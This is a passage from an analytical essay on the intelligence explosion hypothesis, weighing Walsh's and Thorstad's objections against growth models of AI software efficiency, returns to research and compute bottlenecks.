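That cap comes partly from the way Luuk measures intelligence. Because β is a probability, nothing can score above 1, so a system that starts at 0.1 can improve at most tenfold, while one that starts at 0.001 can improve up to a thousandfold. Luuk also assumes that intelligence has no effect on how long a test takes, so the model leaves out the possibility that a smarter designer could invent a quicker test. The model does show that when each test takes a fixed time, there is a limit to how much a designer can gain by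 choosing tests better.

### Faster dogs and better learners

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that runaway growth would follow. Three of his six arguments concern diminishing returns, limits to intelligence and problems too complex for any computer. The other three concern what intelligence is and how it improves.

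The best-known argument is the "fast-thinking dog", which Walsh adapts from Vinge. Some people expect superintelligence because silicon is faster than brain tissue and keeps getting faster. Walsh replies that a dog with a faster brain would still be unlikely to play chess. In his later book *2062*, he adds that it would still dream of squirrels and sticks, but more quickly.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, and adds that machines might also have more powerful mental representations or begin as emulations of human brains. At that speed, an emulated researcher would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. The dog argument shows that speed cannot replace ability, but Good's loop starts with a machine that already has the ability to design machines. Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence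 Explode?* that a mind running faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation but receives less information for each hour of its own thought. Its decisions should improve at first, but there may be a limit to how much it can do with the information it has.

Walsh also asks why the runaway should begin at human-level intelligence. People might be clever enough to build a machine that surpasses them, yet that machine might not be clever enough to improve on itself. In *2062* he argues that the tipping point could lie far above the human level but is unlikely to lie below it, because people could probably simulate such a machine today and the process would already have started. This reasoning works only if intelligence has levels on a single scale, which Walsh denies in the same extract. Without such a scale, a machine can be "below" people by many measures and still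 start the runaway, as Chalmers allowed.

Walsh considers his argument about "meta-intelligence" one of his strongest. He accuses believers in the singularity of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. That didn't make it a faster learner, and its skill didn't improve deep learning, the method behind it. When Walsh wrote, human researchers had made all such improvements. People also find it much easier to get better at a task than at learning in general.

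Deep Speech 2 couldn't improve deep learning because it wasn't built to design learning algorithms. But AI research is also a task, and a machine that does it well improves machine learning. Ord lists early cases in which researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, multiply matrices more efficiently and help write the code for new AI systems. He calls these minor examples of partial automation, but they mean that Walsh's remark that our own intelligence had produced every advance is now out of date. Walsh's distinction still matters in a narrower form. For the loop to continue, an AI that does AI research has to produce a successor that is better at AI research, not just at transcription or chess.

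The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Yampolskiy replied to all six of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) and pointed out that he himself had published similar ones a year earlier. He agreed that the singularity might not happen, but leaned towards thinking it would.

### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Walsh, like Chalmers, notes that the shape of the growth depends on the scale, but he sets the issue aside by assuming that some reasonable scale exists. Ord thinks the choice of scale matters much more. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide what number to give each one, and that decision affects the shape of the curve.

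Chess shows how. Players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one against the weaker player. A lead of 800 points means a hundred to one, because each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a chess program starts with a rating of 2000 and gains 400 points every decade, while an opponent stays at 2000. Leaving draws aside, the program's progress looks like this:

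| Decades passed | Elo rating | Odds of beating the opponent | Chance of beating the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 2800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 3200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially, and the chance of winning has almost stopped rising by the third decade, though all three columns describe the same games. The claim that chess programs improve only linearly is therefore a claim about Elo ratings. It doesn't show that chess differs from a field where progress looks exponential on some other measure.

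Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the condition for singular growth is the same for all measures related in this way. The infinity can still disappear if we switch to a measure with a maximum, such as accuracy. Suppose a system does hour-long tasks with 90% accuracy, and its accuracy rises by one percentage point a year. Its average time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five years, 50 after eight and 100 after nine. After ten years, its accuracy reaches 100% and the average time between failures is infinite.

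A measure of intelligence can go to infinity even when the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord borrows the physicists' term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from the way we measure something. Hutter had worked out a similar case in 2012. He gave perfect chess a score of 1 and imagined a program whose score, I, climbs steadily towards it. If we rescale the score as 1 ÷ (1 − I), it goes to infinity as the program reaches perfect play.

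The same caution applies to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Ord compares it to the time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

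Mathematical definitions of intelligence do not settle which measure is right. Hutter favours a measure that averages an agent's performance over all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and gives a score between 0 and 1. He does not conclude that this maximum rules out an intelligence explosion, because people may be far below it, and near the top a tiny lead might decide which agent wins. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses a different measure. Under that measure, no machine of the idealised kind studied can design a more intelligent one by itself, although several designers working together might. Each result depends on its measure and assumptions, so we can't infer from either what a real AI company's systems could do.

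However, the scale used for intelligence does not affect the year in which a machine first designs a better machine without help, or how long the next one takes. A claim about time is therefore easier to test than a claim about the shape of a curve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, suggests that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Testing this still requires estimating what people would have achieved in that century without AI, but not measuring intelligence.

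### The narrower claim about AI research

Defenders of the thesis have tried to make it independent of any human-centred idea of intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopt Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as the power to bring about what one prefers, divided by the resources used. This avoids a human standard, but they want it to apply across many domains, so the problem of how to weight those domains remains.

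Chalmers's substitute was a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability. In the talk that Pigliucci heard, Chalmers called it only "G", and Pigliucci complained in his IEET piece that Chalmers had not specified the quantity, the cognitive abilities it was linked to, or the mathematical function linking them. The obvious answer is to specify the quantity, for example as the "better-than-human capacity for AI design" that Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote of. Vinding quotes their phrase in *When Machines Improve Machines*, but doubts that the arrival of an AI with this capacity would change as much as they supposed. The Alignment Forum's *intelligence explosion* defines an explosion as a machine getting fast, consistent returns from work on its own cognitive powers over an extended period.

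Restricting the argument to AI research answers much of this section's criticism, including the objections about octopuses and IQ tests. One can compare two AI researchers, human or machine, by how much time and computing power each needs to produce a model that reaches a given standard. The second premise also becomes almost true by definition, because the ability in question is the ability to build AI.

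Defenders who argue only for an explosion in AI research can no longer use Good's argument that human intelligence would be left far behind, because he assumed a machine that was better at everything from the start. An explosion in AI research could be the narrow kind that Chalmers allowed for, and the claim that it would spread to other abilities needs its own evidence. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI system excel in fields where no clean algorithm can rate the results. AI research itself also requires several abilities, and a machine that excels only at writing code still has to wait for people to choose the experiments. The proportionality thesis remains open as well, because a better AI researcher does not necessarily build a successor that is better by the same proportion.

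Many recent mathematical models narrow the claim further by tracking the efficiency of AI software instead of its ability. They assume an AI that does research as well as a person and calculate how many copies of it can run on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since these researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but he says an actual model of an intelligence explosion is still missing.

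## Whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder

A labour explosion adds AI researchers, but they face harder problems because their predecessors have already made the easy improvements. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. Yudkowsky posed the question more generally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), arguing that the key issue was how much a system gains from cognitive reinvestment, the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. He looked for evidence in human evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs. He also proposed that each side of the debate write down the curve of returns it believed in and say which curves the historical evidence had already ruled out.

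Few people took up the proposal at first. The most detailed case against the thesis and the best mathematical defence of it are both about whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder, and they use some of the same data.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long, and gives five reasons.

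Thorstad first argues that fast growth usually subsides, so anyone who predicts a long run of accelerating growth needs unusually good evidence. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and according to a famous model published in 1960, it would reach infinity by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good warning against extrapolating from past trends, but it is weaker against Good's argument, which relies on a proposed mechanism instead.

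Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each catch takes longer than the last. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty FDA-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

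His main example is Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news story about an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry is falling by about 6.8% a year.

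One cause of this decline is the growing amount a researcher has to know, and Thorstad agrees that machines would cope with this better than people. But the easy discoveries run out whether people or machines are looking for them, and even a small decline becomes a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow the process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but not the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. The best transistors are already about ten atoms wide, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

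Thorstad's last reason is that adding computing power raises intelligence less than people suppose. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) attributes half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, which had grown by between 38% and 145% a year in these fields since 1990. Over a decade, the lower rate multiplies computing power by 25 and the higher one by nearly 8,000. Thorstad emphasises that performance rose only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he doubts many people would accept.

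Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has risen exponentially. Chess provides one, since a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But this doesn't settle the disagreement, because someone still has to show which measure tracks the ability to do AI research. The same problem affects scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's prediction error to the data and computing power used to train it. Thorstad points out that the error falls too slowly in these formulas to support singular growth, but the formulas don't measure how much a given drop in error improves a model's ability to do research.

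### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad has further objections to Chalmers's use of Turing as evidence for the proportionality thesis. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also thinks Chalmers confused intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. A self-improvement loop also requires the new machine to be good at design, and it's not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These objections succeed and leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

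Bostrom offered five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that improvement would be easy. Three of them are that engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it runs faster, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or give a system more hardware. Thorstad finds it plausible that each would help, but he sees no reason to think that any would lead all the way to superintelligence, and he notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom's other two reasons are that a single clever insight about software might be enough, and that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to use that ability to improve itself. Thorstad replies that these restate the hope of an explosion without adding evidence for it.

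Bostrom inferred from the history of computing that recalcitrance falls as a system improves. If capacity has doubled every 18 months under a roughly constant design effort, the same effort has produced larger and larger gains. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because chip research came to need 18 times as many people, and that capacity is not the same as intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

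The growth in effort alone can't support that conclusion. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, not for one more doubling. Thorstad's figure covers 1971 to 2014, and at one doubling every two years, chip density grew about three-million-fold over that period. A year's gain in density was also about three million times larger at the end than at the start, for 18 times the effort. Measured in units of density, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom supposed. Thorstad therefore has to rely on his other answer, that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware. If every doubling of hardware adds the same small amount of intelligence, an 18-fold rise in the effort per doubling is an 18-fold rise in recalcitrance.

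### A model with diminishing returns built in

Most defenders of the thesis accept that ideas get harder to find. They argue that the supply of AI researchers could grow even faster than the difficulty. The economist Charles Jones published a growth model in 1995 that makes it possible to compare the two, and Ord explains how recent writers have applied it to AI. Its central equation is:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

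A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols measure the obstacles:

- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort and problems of coordination. It is at most 1. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 74%.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then by the time technology is four times better, the same team produces half the percentage growth it used to.

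With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially whenever β is above 0. Jones suggested that it had grown exponentially in the past because better technology had allowed the population to grow too.

To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do research as well as people and supply all the labour. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

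L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k. The equation then has the form k × A^r, where the growth exponent r is 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, r is greater than 1 and growth is singular.

Writers often express the same condition as a returns ratio, λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The ratio comes from solving Jones's equation for research effort that grows at a steady percentage rate. In the long run, efficiency (A) then rises in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power λ/β. At a ratio of 1.6, one doubling of effort brings 1.6 doublings of efficiency and, with fixed chips, 1.6 doublings of the AI workforce. The larger workforce finishes the next doubling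 of effort sooner. If the ratio is below 1, the workforce grows more slowly than the effort it has to supply, and each doubling of effort takes longer than the last.

Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and k is 0.7 a year. The table compares three cases: λ larger than β, λ smaller than β, and plain exponential growth.

| Years passed | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 (exponent 1.3, ratio 1.6) | Plain exponential (exponent 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 (exponent 0.7, ratio 0.625) |
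|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 450 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| 5 | infinite after about 4.8 years | 33 | 11 |

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the solution is A = (1 − 0.21t)^(−10/3), where t is the time in years. A reaches infinity after about 4.8 years, when 0.21t equals 1, and each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. Swapping the two values gives A = (1 + 0.21t)^(10/3), and each doubling then takes 23% longer than the one before.

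Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. A fall in research productivity does not rule one out either. In the explosive case, by the time software is four times as efficient, four times as many AI researchers are working on it, but its percentage growth rate is only about 1.5 times what it was. Each researcher therefore contributes 62% less growth than before, even though overall growth is accelerating.

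Seen this way, the history of Moore's law supports the thesis more than it supports Thorstad's view. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. That implies a returns ratio of about 5, far above 1. Ord notes that Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law. However, the returns calculation attributes all the progress to researchers and none to the increasingly expensive factories and equipment they used, which more AI labour would not provide on its own. It also covers only past progress, and Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has.

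### Explosive growth in the whole economy

Across the economy as a whole, returns to research look much worse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes Bloom and his co-authors' finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. According to the essay, this seems to severely undercut forecasts that AI will cause explosive economic growth, usually defined as 30% a year or more. Bloom and his co-authors estimated a returns ratio of about 0.32, which means that doubling research effort yields about a third of a doubling in productivity.

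Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study trends in AI, argued in 2023 that explosive growth could happen despite this. If AI workers can replace people, an economy can invest its output in more machines and AI workers as well as in research. Suppose that doubling the machines and workers multiplies output by 2^α, and that doubling research multiplies it by a further 2^0.32. Doubling everything then multiplies output by 2^(α + 0.32), which is more than double whenever α is above 0.68. The extra output pays for a more than proportionate increase in machines, workers and research next time, so growth accelerates even though both kinds of investment have diminishing returns.

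The essay replies that this assumes what it needs to show. It predicts that the return of 0.32 will fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It also questions whether increasing returns in one industry carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but its customers will eventually tire of pizza, and much of what it has learned won't help anyone make hamburgers. Finally, someone has to want the extra goods, and a person can consume only so much in a day.

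These are serious objections to an economic explosion, but they matter much less for AI research. Progress in AI software doesn't depend on customers wanting more of everything, and a single company can use its own improvements. The author accepts that unlimited AI labour might work "for research outputs", and he expects an intelligence explosion that speeds up science, but not sustained economic growth of 30% a year. However, Erdil and Besiroglu's reply doesn't support the case for a software-only explosion. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can't reinvest its output in more hardware, so the returns to research have to be high enough on their own, and a ratio of 0.32 would be far too low.

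The same argument came up in the comments on Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper, *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. One commenter objected that standard growth models predict singular growth if AI can do most economically useful work and people can turn output into more AI workers, even if research has strongly diminishing returns. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad had presented diminishing returns as one of five reasons for scepticism, not as a decisive obstacle, and had argued that the leading arguments for the hypothesis were too weak to overcome those reasons. The defender added that the commenter was discussing an economic singularity, while Thorstad had written about a technological one.

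The defender describes the paper accurately, but Thorstad addresses arguments by philosophers. The economists' model is a different argument, and people can check its premises. Thorstad mentions that some defenders build diminishing research productivity into their models, and he treats this as a concession. But their models also show that research productivity can diminish without stopping an intelligence explosion.

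The commenter also said that growth had accelerated for most of human history. The defender replied that an economy growing ten times as fast as today's would not be accelerating if its rate stayed constant, and that growth had historically moved from slower to faster phases, each at most exponential. The economist Michael Kremer's work supports the commenter. As Ord describes it, Kremer (1993) found that over the past million years, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population, which is a pattern of singular growth. So a feedback loop between people and ideas can keep speeding up for a very long time, but this one did so over many thousands of years, and Thorstad's population figures show that it didn't continue.

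Another commenter disputed that a single bottleneck is enough to slow AI progress, arguing that if data runs short, developers can write algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. If algorithms stop improving, they can add data and computing power. This criticism is fair, but it shows only that developers can replace one input with another to some extent. The central question about the limits that computing power sets is how far they can do so.

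### Estimates for AI software

A software-only explosion depends on the returns ratio for AI software. Ord cites several attempts to model such an explosion, including those by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025). Later work by Davidson and colleagues (2026) tracks software efficiency, as in the equations above. In other models, AI gradually takes over the labour while people do the rest.

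*Rebooting the Singularity*, a draft paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, uses the 2024 estimates and answers recent philosophical critics such as Thorstad. When Kirk-Giannini shared the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter checked the figures. The draft gave a returns ratio of 1.51 for linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, but the commenter found a middle estimate of 1.077 in the original table. The draft also gave the lower end of a 90% interval as 0.082, but the interval ran from 0.82 to 2.42.

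Kirk-Giannini agreed that 0.082 was a mistake. He said he had meant to take the other figures from a column of "naive" estimates, which use a simpler calculation, because he thought they depended less on the choice of model. He missed one, so the draft gave 1.58 instead of 1.66. So for linear programming, the choice of method alone appears to change the ratio from about 1.1 to about 1.5.

That difference matters a great deal. The next table shows how long software would take to become about a thousand times as efficient, which is ten doublings, if λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year.

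| Returns ratio | Where the figure comes from | How each doubling compares with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | The American economy as a whole | takes 3.2 times as long | about 58,000 years |
| 0.82 | Low end of the 90% interval | takes 13% longer | 18 years |
| 1 | Exponential growth, for comparison | takes the same time | 10 years |
| 1.077 | Linear programming, more complex model | takes 4% less time | 8.4 years |
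| 1.51 | Linear programming, simpler calculation | takes 17% less time | 5.0 years |
| 2.42 | High end of the 90% interval | takes 28% less time | 3.5 years |

A ratio of 1.077 counts as explosive because any ratio above 1 eventually leads to infinity in the equation. But over the first thousandfold gain, it saves less than two of the ten years that ordinary exponential growth would take. At 0.82, growth slows and there is no explosion, yet software still becomes a thousand times as efficient within two decades. The uncertainty in these estimates therefore covers very different futures, and whether the ratio is above 1 is only part of what matters.

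The estimates have other weaknesses. Linear programming is a well-studied field of software, but its returns may differ from those of AI research. Software developers have also had more and more computing power for their experiments. If some of their progress came from that extra power, the return to research labour alone is lower than the estimated ratio. The model also assumes that λ and β stay constant, but an explosion would soon take research far beyond the conditions in which anyone had measured them. Thorstad's pond analogy gives a reason to expect β to rise as the easy ideas run out.

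The forum commenter also questioned whether the figures fit the equation. Erdil and his colleagues had estimated their middle values with a model that contains extra terms, so β might not mean the same thing in their model as in Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's. Kirk-Giannini replied that this problem doesn't affect the simpler estimates. But those estimates avoid it by leaving things out, which is also a reason for caution. This evidence makes a ratio above 1 for AI software plausible, but it is too thin to establish it.

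### Whether more computing power means more researchers

All these calculations assume that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the amount of research labour. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's draft rejected that assumption. He pointed to OpenAI's results, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in accuracy. This is close to Thorstad's argument from chess and weather prediction. The commenter also argued that copies of one AI system are worth less than a team of people with different ideas, training and backgrounds.

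Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a researcher can work on different problems at the same time, unlike a single system given longer to think about one question. He imagined a talented researcher named Ava at a leading lab. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could learn new things and develop ideas of their own. A lab that hired more people instead would soon run out of candidates as good as Ava, so her copies might be better on average than the new recruits. The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava would be very useful, but he expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory" where everyone had the same blind spots.

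The draft uses γ (gamma) for the rate at which research labour grows with effective computing power, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If γ is 1, as Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default, doubling one doubles the other. If it is lower, research labour becomes:

L = (C × A)^γ

The growth exponent is then 1 + γλ − β, and an explosion requires γλ to exceed β. In the example that reached infinity in 4.8 years, λ was 0.8 and β was 0.5, so γ would have to stay above 0.625. At 0.6, growth would be slightly slower than exponential.

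Kirk-Giannini's argument about accuracy is the stronger one. Two copies of a competent researcher can run two experiments, whether or not doubling the computing power would make either copy more accurate. The objection about groupthink is harder to answer. It is an objection to λ, which accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Economists estimate λ from human researchers, who differ from one another, and identical AI researchers might duplicate far more work. Developers could train them to differ, but how much that would help is an empirical question. The assumption that γ is about 1 also makes sense only for AI that can already do a researcher's whole job. If a person has to check a system's work, running a second copy doesn't give the company two researchers.

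### The retreat to a weaker thesis

Many philosophers who defend the thesis now claim less than Good did. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, is supported by better arguments and is much less vulnerable to the objections. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

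In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad complained that people were using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said. He argued that until very recently everyone had meant the strong version, and that a claim without the acceleration is "an entirely different claim" that needs a separate discussion. He acknowledged that some researchers had built models to answer him, but said he had more often received other kinds of response.

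Thorstad is right that these are different claims, but the weak one is not as new as he suggests. Chalmers allowed decades for each step after human-level AI, and Thorstad notes that Chalmers modelled the explosion with exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate. More importantly, showing that people have changed their position doesn't show that the new position is false. Three of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt concern obstacles that would eventually slow growth, which the weak thesis allows. When λ was 0.5 and β was 0.8, ideas became harder to find faster than the AI workforce could make up for it, and there was no explosion, but the software still became eleven times as efficient in five years.

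## What a self-improving system still needs from outside

Suppose AI researchers spend a week thinking of an idea and writing the code for it, then wait a week while computers run the experiment. If AI systems did the first week's work ten times as fast, this two-week cycle would take 7.7 days, and research would go 1.8 times as fast. If they did it instantly, the experiment would still take a week, so research would go only twice as fast.

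The limit on the speedup depends on how much of the research cycle is spent waiting. If waiting takes up nine tenths of the time, even instant thinking speeds research up by only 11%. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers with brains 1,000 times faster would make progress 50 times as fast, which implies that researchers thinking at ordinary speed spend only about 2% of their time waiting.

Experiments on software are at least quicker than most. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to make every discovery in a digital field, where each test took one unit, and 902 in a physical field, where each test took 100. But AI research has slow steps too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every new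 generation needed a full run of that length, a company could produce only four a year. Chan and his co-authors, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, say a company could get round this by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by making training efficient enough to shorten the runs. They don't know how much either would help.

### How far thinking can replace computing power

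The two-week cycle is too rigid, because a company short of chips can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early or think harder about which ones to run. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well one input can replace another. If this elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input caps output.

The standard formula, with equal weight on computing power and labour, is:

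research output = (½ × computing power^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is 1 − 1/elasticity. If both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1. Suppose computing power then stays fixed while labour grows a hundredfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 2 ÷ (1 + 1/100), or 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and output rises to (½ + ½ × √100)², or about 30. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of computing power and labour.

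| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

The first row matches the two-week cycle because two equally long steps that must happen in sequence behave like inputs with an elasticity of 0.5.

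Research continues under a ceiling, and the ceiling rises in proportion to computing power, so a company that triples its chips also triples its ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But a software-only explosion would have to happen faster than the chips arrive.

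Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, applied this formula with an elasticity of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. They concluded that such an explosion would stall before software became ten times as efficient. In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson calculated that an elasticity near 0.7 would cap progress at about six times its present speed, but he doubted that a figure from manufacturing applies to AI research.

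### Whitfill and Wu's estimate

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies do. They first worked out how its value affects the conditions for an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, the returns ratio has to exceed 1, as in Jones's growth model. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, the ratio has to exceed 2, because labour provides only half of the research effort. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can only explode if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

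They estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. A company that wants its research done as cheaply as possible will use more of whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one can replace the other. When wages double relative to the price of computing power, the company uses twice as much computing power per employee if the elasticity is 1, and four times as much if it is 2.

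The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The headcounts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Some of the wages come from company accounts, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of computing power on the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They had almost no data on how much computing power the companies used for research. According to a news report, OpenAI's research computing was a third of its training computing in 2024, so they assumed that ratio for every company in every year.

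With raw computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58. For each doubling of wages relative to the price of computing power, companies used about six times as much computing power per employee, which suggests that computing power and employees can easily replace each other. When Whitfill and Wu instead used the number of "near-frontier" experiments, meaning trial runs close in size to the company's largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

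The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computing power got much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could easily replace staff. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that could replace experiments with thinking would have cut back on them, but these companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests they needed the experiments.

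| Version of the analysis | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving similar results, but changing how they calculate the price of computing power moves the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the key threshold of 1. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because at 0.89, with equal weights on labour and computing power, unlimited labour could still speed up research about 300-fold.

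The second estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research computing is always a third of training computing. Under that assumption, the result depends on whether companies with a given amount of training computing employed fewer people when their relative wages were higher. They didn't, but they may have kept hiring for other reasons, such as a surge in investment. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu accept that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed a lot over the years.

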